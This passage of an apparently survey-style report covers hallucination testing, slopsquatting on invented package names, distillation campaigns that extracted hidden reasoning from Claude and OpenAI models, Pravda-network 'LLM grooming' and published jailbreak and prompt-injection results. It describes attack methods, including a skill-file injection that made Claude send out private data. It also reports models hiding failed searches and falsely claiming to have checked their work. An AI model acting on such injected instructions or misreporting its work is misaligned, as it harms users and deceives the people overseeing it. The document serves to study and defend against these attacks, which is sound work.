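The new model is five times better and looks only twice as good, because most of the errors that the judge reports for it are false alarms. If people also grade a few hundred of the replies, the tester can estimate how often the judge catches an error (d) and how often it raises a false alarm (f), and then correct the result:

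true rate = (reported rate − f)/(d − f).

For the new model, this gives (6.7% − 5%)/(90% − 5%) = 2%. The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on both models, which may not be true if, for example, one writes much longer answers.

A long reply is more likely to fail a test for any factual mistake, because each extra claim could be wrong. But it also has more chances to earn points when a judge scores it against a checklist. To adjust for this, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowered Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. A tester who sees a change in hallucination rate should first check whether the replies have become shorter.

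### Whether search tools and longer reasoning help

A search tool ought to help most with arbitrary facts such as birthdays, but it can introduce new errors if the model chooses the wrong search terms, misreads a page, or trusts a false one. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs its own knowledge to search well, since it may have to understand an acronym before it can look anything up. AA-Omniscience excludes tools, so a bad score on it does not show that a product with search will be unreliable.

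OpenAI also tested whether models disclose a failed search. It gave them tasks that would normally need a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted the final replies that did not mention the problem. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. In a related test, OpenAI chose coding tasks likely to lead a model to make false claims, such as that it had checked its work. Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that its own products use to discourage this behaviour, so the results do not show how often it occurs in those products.

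Longer reasoning helps when a model can work out the answer, as when DeepSeek-R1 counts letters. The evidence that it helps is much weaker for facts that a model either remembers or doesn't. GPT-5.6 Sol had its 92% rate at maximum effort, and GPT-5.5 Pro did no better than the standard version on false premises. Astra's advantage over Sol on flagged conversations was largest at low reasoning settings. More reasoning might therefore remove some of Sol's errors, but this comparison is between two models and does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

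To measure that effect, a developer can hold the model and the questions fixed and vary only the tools and the reasoning setting. Four runs are enough to start with: low and high reasoning, each with search on and off. The report should give wrong answers and abstentions separately for each run. If search cuts wrong answers from 30% to 10% and abstentions from 20% to 2%, the model has become more useful, but its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions combined, has risen from 60% to 83%.

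## Studies of invented software packages

Some argue that hallucination is a security problem because an attacker can exploit any falsehood they can predict. The best-studied example is a coding assistant that recommends a software package that does not exist. Others consider hallucination a reliability problem rather than a security one, because nobody has attacked the model and the remedy is a better model.

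Packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers publish in public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A single command downloads and installs a package by name. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, describes how an attacker can use this:

1. The attacker asks a model many programming questions and collects the package names in its answers that do not exist.
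2. The attacker registers some of these names and publishes malicious code under them.
3. Later, a developer asks the model a similar question and gets one of the names.
4. The developer, or a coding agent, installs the package, and the attacker's code runs.

Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads, so the attacker does not need the access required to poison a dataset or a checkpoint. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, credit Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with naming the attack slopsquatting. The name combines "AI slop" with typosquatting, the older trick of registering misspellings of popular packages.

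Hillah and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence for the sceptics. They had six models write code for 189 realistic tasks, and none of the 1,134 answers imported an invented package. The models invented packages only when the researchers added prompts about obscure or made-up libraries. The researchers call slopsquatting a tail risk, meaning that it is rare but very harmful. However, the realistic tasks mostly involved well-known libraries, so they gave the models little occasion to invent packages.

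### Rates in 2024 and 2026

The usual baseline is *We Have a Package for You!*, which Spracklen and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026) gives the total as 440,445 invented names out of about 2.23 million. The often-quoted "one in five" comes from this total and mostly reflects the open models.

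Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. Half the questions came from the programming forum Stack Overflow and half from a language model, and each model answered each question once. The paper first appeared in May, and these figures come from its corrected November version.

| Model | Invented, share of package mentions | Answers with an invented name | Refused or gave no usable code |
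|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini is the worst model by the first measure and the best by the second, largely because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions. Excluding those questions, about 3.1% of its answers contain an invented name, which ranks it in the middle of the models.

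The commercial models had hardly improved since 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model of the five, now matched them. All five invented more names in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the earlier pattern. Across the models, invented names made up 2.3–3.1% of package mentions on the Stack Overflow questions and 4.8–5.4% on the machine-written ones, so a tester who used only the forum questions would have reported a much lower rate.

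The questions have been public since January 2025, so the models may have trained on them, which would make the rates too low. None of the models could look up names in a registry, although some coding agents can.

### Why repetition matters more than the average

Suppose two models each name a million packages. The first invents 5% of them but never repeats an invented name, so an attacker who registers 100 of its past inventions reaches no users. The second invents only 1%, or 10,000, but 500 of those are the same name, so an attacker who registers that name could reach 500 users.

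When Spracklen and colleagues asked models the same question ten times, 43% of the invented package names came back every time and 58% appeared at least twice, according to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*. Churilov's 2026 study has no comparable figure because it used only one answer per question.

The study found that all five models invented 104 of the same names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These 104 names were less than 5% of the 2,282 different names that the models invented, but they accounted for 2,699 (42%) of the 6,363 times that a model used an invented name. Each came up about 26 times on average, while the other names averaged fewer than two. An attacker who registered one of these 104 names could therefore reach customers of four AI companies.

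Churilov suggests that the models learned the same wrong names from the same web pages, or applied the same naming conventions too widely. In either case, one company cannot fix the problem in its competitors' models by retraining its own.

An attacker could not register every shared name. Four of the npm names begin with "@ember/", a prefix under which only its owner can publish. PyPI's security team reviewed an earlier list of more than 100 Python names and found that 41 could still be registered. A useful test report would therefore state which names recur, which other models invent them, and whether an outsider could register them.

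Testers need varied prompts to find invented package names. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) describes HFuzzer, a testing tool that generates more diverse coding tasks than an earlier method and found a larger number of distinct invented names.

### How a correct answer gets counted as an invention

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.62–6.10% and 127 shared names. The corrected rates are about a fifth lower for every model, mainly because the original test had two mistakes.

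The larger mistake was to look up import names in a list of package names. A Python programmer installs a package called opencv-python but writes "import cv2" to use it, so a test that looks for "cv2" in the list will count correct code as a hallucination. The other mistake was to use package lists from 2025, which lacked packages registered since then.

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the correction reduced the count of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 belonged to packages that already existed, and 44 were names that no registry would accept. Hillah and colleagues avoided the same error. Their realistic tasks produced 24 apparent inventions, all of which were correct import names.

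The new version checks each name against the live registries, by two methods and in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. It also compares each package's creation date with the date of the model's answer. A test that checked only whether the package exists today would count an invented name as correct if an attacker had since registered it. Import names need an exception, since "import cv2" is correct. But "pip install cv2" would install whatever someone has registered under that name, so Churilov still counts the name in that command as a possible invention.

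In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) warn against counting Python's standard-library modules, which do not appear in PyPI, as inventions. Doing so raised the measured rate of invented Python packages by up to 9.4 percentage points. They conclude that previous work overstated the problem by this much. That conclusion is too broad, since Churilov looked for standard-library modules among the supposed inventions and found none.

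### Defences on small models

Djire and colleagues tested seven defences on eight open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The models had to recommend packages for 1,000 tasks in each of four programming languages. The table gives the average share of invented packages for four of the defences:

- **Retrieval** searches a registry for packages that fit the task and adds five of them to the prompt.
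- **Self-refinement** has the model criticise and revise its own answer.
- **Greedy decoding** always picks the likeliest next token instead of choosing with some randomness.
- **DoLa** compares the predictions of early and late layers to bring out facts stored in the late ones.

| Defence | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 23.4% | 35.1% | 38.2% | 29.7% |
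| Retrieval | 11.5% | 36.1% | 11.7% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Self-refinement | 19.0% | 18.1% | 31.9% | 33.4% | 25.6% |
| Greedy decoding | 19.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% | 34.7% | 25.6% |
| DoLa | 32.3% | 35.0% | 46.5% | 38.1% | 38.0% |

Retrieval has the best average of the defences, but it made seven of the eight models worse in JavaScript. Djire and colleagues suspect that the npm search index or its settings caused this. With any of those seven models, a company that writes only JavaScript would have been better off with no defence than with retrieval, so developers need to test each language separately.

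A model can also lower its rate of invented packages by recommending almost no packages. Djire and colleagues therefore scored both whether the packages were real and whether they suited the task, and found that greedy decoding best balanced the two.

In a harder test, the prompt told the model to install and use a package that did not exist. Without a defence, between 47% and 93% of the packages in the answers did not exist. Retrieval or self-refinement gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language. These results matter for agents that read instructions from strangers, but repeating a false name from the prompt is a different failure from inventing one.

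Other defences work while the model is writing. *PackMonitor* (2026), for example, monitors package names. But any defence that only checks whether a name is in the registry will approve an invented name once an attacker has registered it.

### When the suspect package already exists

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector for hallucinated package names, aimed at models that developers run on their own computers. It first checks whether the package exists on PyPI. If it does, a classifier predicts whether it is suspicious, mainly from the number of listed maintainers and whether it links to GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. Over 385 runs, the detector made 823 checks and flagged 179 names as hallucinated. About half of those names belonged to packages that already existed on PyPI, which Raj and Sahu describe as squats or low-quality lookalikes.

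That description is too strong because the researchers did not check every package, and 36 of the roughly 90 flags were for "pil", the correct import name for Pillow, a well-known image package. Many of these flags probably came from correct code.

Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four of the paper's names on PyPI and found all four. One of them, tabula, is a tool for formatting text tables that was last updated in 2012, long before coding assistants could have invented the name. A developer who installed it instead of tabula-py, which extracts tables from PDF files, would have the wrong package but would not necessarily be under attack. The finding still supports Raj and Sahu's practical point that a package's existence does not show that it is the right one.

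Raj and Sahu also tried passing failed requests from a small Llama model to a larger one. The larger model failed on 71 of the 85 requests, often inventing the same names. They recommend a fallback model from a different family but did not test this, and Churilov's results make it less certain to work. The two Claude models had one of the lowest overlaps in invented names, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, from different companies, had the highest.

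A developer can test the whole system with a private copy of the registry. The developer adds harmless packages under the names that the model invents most often, gives the agent ordinary tasks, and counts how many of these packages the agent installs. This tests whether the installation controls work even when a package with the invented name exists.

### Who has registered invented names

The best-known cases are demonstrations by researchers. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed that models recommended a package called huggingface-cli instead of the real huggingface_hub, so he registered an empty package under the invented name. According to Aikido, a security company, the package had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba had copied the invented command into the instructions for one of its projects.

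In January 2026, Aikido's Charlie Eriksen registered react-codeshift, a package name that a model had apparently invented by combining the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Mynavi News reports that references to it had spread to 237 code repositories through instructions written for AI agents, and that downloads continued after Eriksen registered it. Both cases show that people or agents will download a package whose name a model invented, though neither case caused harm.

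The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) describes a third demonstration, which did not involve hallucination. Researchers registered unclaimed package names that appeared in companies' own documentation, and a large company's coding agent contacted the researchers' server in less than an hour.

The evidence of real attacks is thinner. TechRadar's *"Slopsquatting" attacks are using AI-hallucinated names resembling popular libraries to spread malware* called the threat purely theoretical and knew of no confirmed cases. Later reports describe possible ones:

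- The npm package unused-imports was malicious, and Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks* (2026) presents it as a name that models invent in place of eslint-plugin-unused-imports. DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* describes it as a trap for developers who confuse the two names, which would not require a model.
- Koi Security exposed a campaign called PhantomRaven in October 2025 and linked its package names to slopsquatting, according to Root.cz.
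- Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, tells of an engineer at the software firm Softjourn whose agent suggested an invented name that an attacker had already registered. The engineer checked the package by hand and did not install it. The account is second-hand.

Churilov's more systematic count found that 25 of the 2,282 invented names had been registered within about six months. One package contained malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, some of which researchers may have registered. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the study, but this does not show that attackers chose those names because models had invented them.

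The list of shared names was also accidentally public for six months, which let Churilov check whether publication attracts attackers. One of the 104 shared names was registered in that time, compared with 24 of the other 2,178, or about 1% of each group. The comparison was too small to rule out a moderate effect, since it could reliably detect only a rise to about 10%.

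## Reports of attacks on deployed systems

During 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported large attempts to copy their models through the interfaces that customers use. Nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves, so the reports are better evidence that these attempts happen than of exactly how large they were or how much the copiers gained. There is less public evidence of poisoning outside the laboratory. The best-known dispute is about websites that may influence chatbots through search without changing a model's weights.

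### The disclosures of February 2026

On 12 February, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. The operators wanted the model's written-out reasoning, which is more useful than a bare answer for training another model. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that the operators wanted to reproduce this reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems detected the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's publication as in effect a self-assessment that casts the company as both victim and hero.

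The same day, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo that accused DeepSeek of using disguised methods to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

Anthropic gave much more detail on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and named three Chinese companies: MiniMax (over 13 million exchanges), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000, or about 1%). All three targeted Claude's skill at reasoning, coding or using tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which produces rewards for reinforcement learning, and write harmless replies to politically sensitive questions.

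Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

### Hidden reasoning becomes the target

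In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February and gave totals for five of them. The daily averages below assume that each campaign ran for its whole stated period.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
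| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The other two companies have no totals because they collected data less directly. SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax ran its own reselling service through a shell company.

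The exchanges also served different purposes. Alibaba had Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and trained its Qwen models on the results. It also used Claude to help build its training software. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests. Its customers thought they were using Kimi, Moonshot's own model, and some had submitted passwords and confidential documents.

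By this time, Claude no longer returned its full reasoning. Instead, the interface returned a reference, which the customer's software sent back with the next request so that the model could continue from where it had stopped. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning in a new session.

OpenAI reported a similar method on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. OpenAI sends customers its models' reasoning in encrypted form, and the operators had copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another to decrypt it. They did not break the encryption or reach any stored conversations. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the activity began on 1 July, and that on 24 and 25 July more than 4,000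 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern. That is about four requests per user in two days, far too few to trip an ordinary usage limit. The article adds that OpenAI then found related prompts from more than 15,000 users and said it had stopped the whole group by 28 July.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that the 16,000 requests were attempts and that OpenAI did not publish how many succeeded. OpenAI also did not name the models involved. But outside researchers have confirmed that the method could work. In early July, they fed encrypted reasoning from leading OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models to weaker models from the same companies, and the weaker models wrote it out in plain text. After the companies acknowledged the problem, the researchers could no longer repeat the attack.

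This weakness is easy to test for before release. A tester can take hidden reasoning from one test account, submit it to another account, a new conversation and every other model the developer still offers, and check whether any of it comes back as readable text. The test should include access through cloud partners, because OpenAI was still working to give partner-hosted versions the same protection.

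### Anthropic's claim of a 90 to 99% fall

On 12 October, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the amount of harvested data by about 90 to 99%. The safeguards limit the movement of reasoning between accounts, use a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and restrict repeat offenders, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic said it had turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue.

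The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes a statement that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" has fallen by 90% to 99%. This figure doesn't cover final answers, which copiers can still train on, as in most of the laboratory attacks described earlier. The range is also wide, since a 90% fall leaves copiers with ten times as much data as a 99% fall. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the figure omits any data taken by methods its systems don't recognise.

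The fall may not last, either. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's main pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Operators have had little time to adapt when a measurement is taken soon after a new safeguard is introduced.

Anthropic also reported a false positive rate below 0.1%. As with the backdoor detectors, the share of flagged requests that are real attacks depends partly on how common attacks are. If one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt, a rate of 0.1% would flag about one innocent request for every real attempt. Without knowing how common attempts are in the traffic, outsiders can't tell whether most of the blocked requests were attacks.

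### How the companies named the culprits

In February, Anthropic said it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's request metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before the resulting model came out, so it could compare the campaign's timing with MiniMax's published plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

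This evidence would be strong if outsiders could examine it, but Anthropic published only descriptions. Attribution is also harder because the companies shared resellers. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the pool an account belongs to does not establish which company sent a given request. Anthropic could be right that all these companies took part and still have attributed some exchanges to the wrong company.

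The growth in the counts is hard to interpret too. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July were about 80 times its total in the February disclosure. DeepSeek may have expanded its campaign, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it. The later total may also include forwarded customer requests, which the February disclosure did not describe.

OpenAI was more cautious, attributing a core cluster of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot but saying it did not know whether a single actor was behind all of it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

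The US government has backed the companies. In April, the White House alleged in a memo that an industrial-scale campaign had been run through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI jointly published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), an advisory for American developers. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

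The agencies may have intelligence of their own, but parts of the advisory are doubtful. It lists twelve models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of them is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1. Later versions of V3 could have used it, but the advisory does not distinguish between versions. Its list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. The advisory also claims that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving a model of that class, and it describes Zhipu as the company targeting Fable. These problems do not show that the central allegation is false, but they are a reason not to treat the advisory as an independent check on the companies' figures.

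Anthropic also has a stake in the argument. It supports US controls on chip exports, and in February it argued that distillation strengthens the case for them. Its reasons were that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends partly on American models and that large-scale copying needs advanced chips. An outside auditor with access to the logs could check the counts without publishing customers' data.

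### What the copying models gained

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value to the copier, since the laboratory copies described earlier hardly improved with a hundred times as many answers. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges might therefore have been more useful than millions of Moonshot's forwarded requests, or they might have been of almost no use.

Anthropic says its research found that distillation can greatly improve a model's coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It says the research also found that a copy can become more capable in dangerous areas, such as biology and hacking, even if the exchanges contain little about them. Anthropic did not publish the measurements with these claims, so readers cannot tell whether it used the controls described earlier.

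The three agencies go further and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They say DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. This is a fair criticism of the figure, but it does not show how much of the model's ability came from that data.

Tom's Hardware reports that in July Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Anthropic cites a US government centre that rated Zhipu's GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far, but this rating does not show where the model learned to hack.

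Settling the question would require training the same model twice, once with the harvested exchanges and once without, and testing both versions. Only the accused companies could do this with the real data.

### Ordinary practice, theft or fraud

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the day after it appeared. It called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives a fuller version of the statement, in which the ministry adds that American companies' own research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models.

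The ministry is right that distillation is a common technique, and Anthropic agrees that it is legitimate in itself. But China's openly released models are available for others to use, while Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies of using false identities and stolen payment cards. The ministry's complaint that American user agreements contain unfair geographic restrictions is more relevant. It could justify objecting to the restrictions, but it could hardly justify using stolen cards to get around them.

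Others object that the complaining companies built their models on other people's work. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* remarks on the irony of these two companies complaining about data theft, and Ars Technica calls Google's talk of intellectual property theft a loaded position. Researchers have recovered nearly complete novels from commercial models, which strengthens the objection. The objection weakens the companies' moral case but is irrelevant to whether the campaigns took place.

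"Theft" may also be the wrong legal term. The Institute for Law & AI considers a trade-secret claim very unlikely to succeed under current US law, at least for distillation as the companies describe it. It also argues that the concept of theft would have no limit if it covered every breach of a provider's terms. It considers the use of false identities and other ways around access restrictions a more serious legal question. The US Treasury has since imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, which need not involve distillation. China's Commerce Ministry says the allegation has no factual basis, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*.

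### When providers secretly answer worse

The agencies advise providers to watch for accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. They also recommend giving worse answers to users suspected of copying a model. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists options including shallower reasoning and switching customers to a less capable model without telling them.

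Secretly giving suspected copiers worse answers makes sense because a copier who noticed would open a new account. But legitimate customers can be mistaken for copiers, because some run automated jobs all night and a new customer with a deadline may use up a subscription in a day. These customers could complain if they were blocked, but may never find out why their answers got worse. Most of the altered answers in the earlier laboratory tests also hardly affected the copy. A developer who plans to follow this advice should measure how often it degrades service to legitimate customers, including those with unusual usage patterns.

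### Malicious models on public hubs

Attackers have uploaded harmful files to public model hubs, but the reported cases mostly involve ordinary malware. In 2024, the security company JFrog found about 100 models containing malicious code on Hugging Face, the largest hub. Some model files use the pickle format, which can contain instructions that run when somebody loads the file. In 2025, another security company, ReversingLabs, found two models on Hugging Face that carried malicious code in pickle files and had evaded the hub's scanner.

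Such a file attacks the computer that opens it. The model inside may answer every question normally, so none of the backdoor tests described earlier would detect the attack. The right defences are to scan the file, load it in an isolated environment, and prefer formats that store only numbers.

A model whose behaviour has been altered is much harder to spot than one that carries malware, because scanners look for harmful code in the file and a poisoned model need not contain any. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited an open model to give one false answer about history but otherwise behave normally, then uploaded it under a name that resembled the original developer's. This was a demonstration, and the malware cases do not show how common real attacks of this kind are.

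### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian news, including false stories, in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers but publish millions of articles a year, so some researchers suspect that the articles are meant to be picked up by software that collects text for chatbots. The researchers call this practice "LLM grooming".

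In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of ten chatbots. It asked each chatbot about 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three prompts per claim: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about 33% of 450 replies, and 56 replies linked to the network's articles.

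Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reached a different conclusion later that year. Of the 416 replies they collected from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the source was unverified or disputed. They attributed these results to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. If the only pages about an invented incident are on Pravda sites, a search will return those pages.

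The choice of questions explains at least part of the gap between 33% and 5%. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the false claim or asked for help in spreading it, so its figure measures how chatbots behave under pressure more than what an ordinary user would see. The 5% from Alyukov and colleagues comes from a small sample and represents only about 21 replies. Even if their explanation is right, the network can still do harm, because a propagandist can create a data void by inventing a story that no reliable outlet has covered yet, and false claims do their damage in the hours before anybody checks them.

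Neither study shows that the network changed a model's weights. A link to a Pravda article is evidence that the chatbot found the page by searching, and the provider can stop that by blocking the site. False claims learned in training would persist with search switched off. Graf and colleagues have shown in small models that claims planted in training data can shift a model's preferences, but they have not shown that the Pravda websites have done this.

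A tester can separate the effect of search results from that of training data by asking the same questions with search on and off. If the false claim disappears when search is off, the search results are the likely cause. If it remains, the model may have learned it in training, or it may be agreeing with a leading question. False claims that first appeared after the training data was collected can serve as a control, because the model cannot have learned them in training. If, with search off, the model accepts these claims as often as the suspected ones, its answers are not evidence of poisoned training data.

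## What developers, standards and laws require to be tested

Developers decide most of what they test before release. Their system cards are the best public evidence of this testing, although each company chooses what to publish. Standards bodies offer lists of risks and some test procedures, nearly all of them voluntary. Binding law applies to fewer systems and usually lets developers decide what counts as passing.

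### What recent developers' documents report

Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project to find gaps in developers' reporting, indexes 28 cards from nine developers. The table below uses OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's 2026 cards for Claude models, and Google's 2025 technical report on Gemma 3, an open-weight model. The Opus 5 figure comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

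| Failure | Model | Published result | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | GPT-6 Astra, no safeguards | Refused 91.5–98.3% of stored attacks, depending on the subject | OpenAI |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria | Four private companies |
| Harmful biology requests | GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | Refused 82.9% of those it should refuse | SecureBio |
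| Harmful requests | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Mixed compared with Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| Prompt injection | GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | 8.5% attack success within 15 attempts | Gray Swan |
| Prompt injection | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% attack success after 15 attempts | Gray Swan's benchmark |
| Hallucination | GPT-6 Astra | Fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in flagged conversations | OpenAI |
| Hallucination | Claude Sonnet 5 | Marked improvement on Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic |
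| Training-data extraction | Gemma 3 | Lower rate than earlier Google models | Google |

OpenAI generated the stored jailbreaks by having other models attack its GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% to 59.0% of them. The comparison exaggerates Astra's advantage, as OpenAI acknowledges, because the prompts were designed to beat earlier models. OpenAI took the good precaution of drawing half of them from an attacker it had not used in training, but a combined score can hide a weakness on that half. If Astra refused every familiar cybersecurity prompt, its combined score of 91.5% would mean that it refused only 83% of the unfamiliar ones.

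The outside companies found no qualifying jailbreak, even though OpenAI gave them a better chance than an ordinary attacker by telling them which safeguard had blocked each attempt. But a jailbreak qualified only if it unlocked enough forbidden behaviour and left the model capable of doing the work well, so the result does not rule out jailbreaks that fell short of this standard. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and the company then added mitigations.

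SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, also reported how stricter refusals affected harmless requests. Astra refused more of the dangerous requests than Sol (82.9% against 66.2%) but allowed fewer of the harmless ones (95.3% against 99%).

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, improved the results. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than through the developer interface without a system prompt. A company that builds its own product on that interface may therefore not get the same results as claude.ai.

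### Two prompt-injection figures from one benchmark

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, gives buyers a rare chance to compare developers. Astra had an 8.5% chance of at least one attack succeeding in 15 attempts, averaged over the behaviours the attacker tries to cause. Sol's figure was 27.0%. On the face of it, Opus 5 is about four times harder to attack than Astra.

That ranking is uncertain. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions in early 2026, and Anthropic may have used a different selection. The safeguards around the two models may also have differed. A fair comparison would use identical attacks and report each model's results with and without its safeguards.

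In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections. If every attempt had the remaining 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, well below Gray Swan's 8.5%. Gray Swan's attacks must therefore have been harder on average. A test plan that used only the 99.79% figure would understate the risk from a persistent attacker with better methods.

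A model's score doesn't replace a test of the product, either. VentureBeat describes an attack on Cowork, an Anthropic product that gives Claude access to a user's folders. The security company PromptArmor hid an instruction in a file that looked like a harmless skill document. Claude then sent private data out through a web domain that the sandbox allowed. The attack worked on Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. The Decoder reports that no attacks on the later Opus 5 succeeded in one setting, but only with a product feature that scans incoming data and blocks dangerous actions. That result doesn't apply to customers who turn the feature off.

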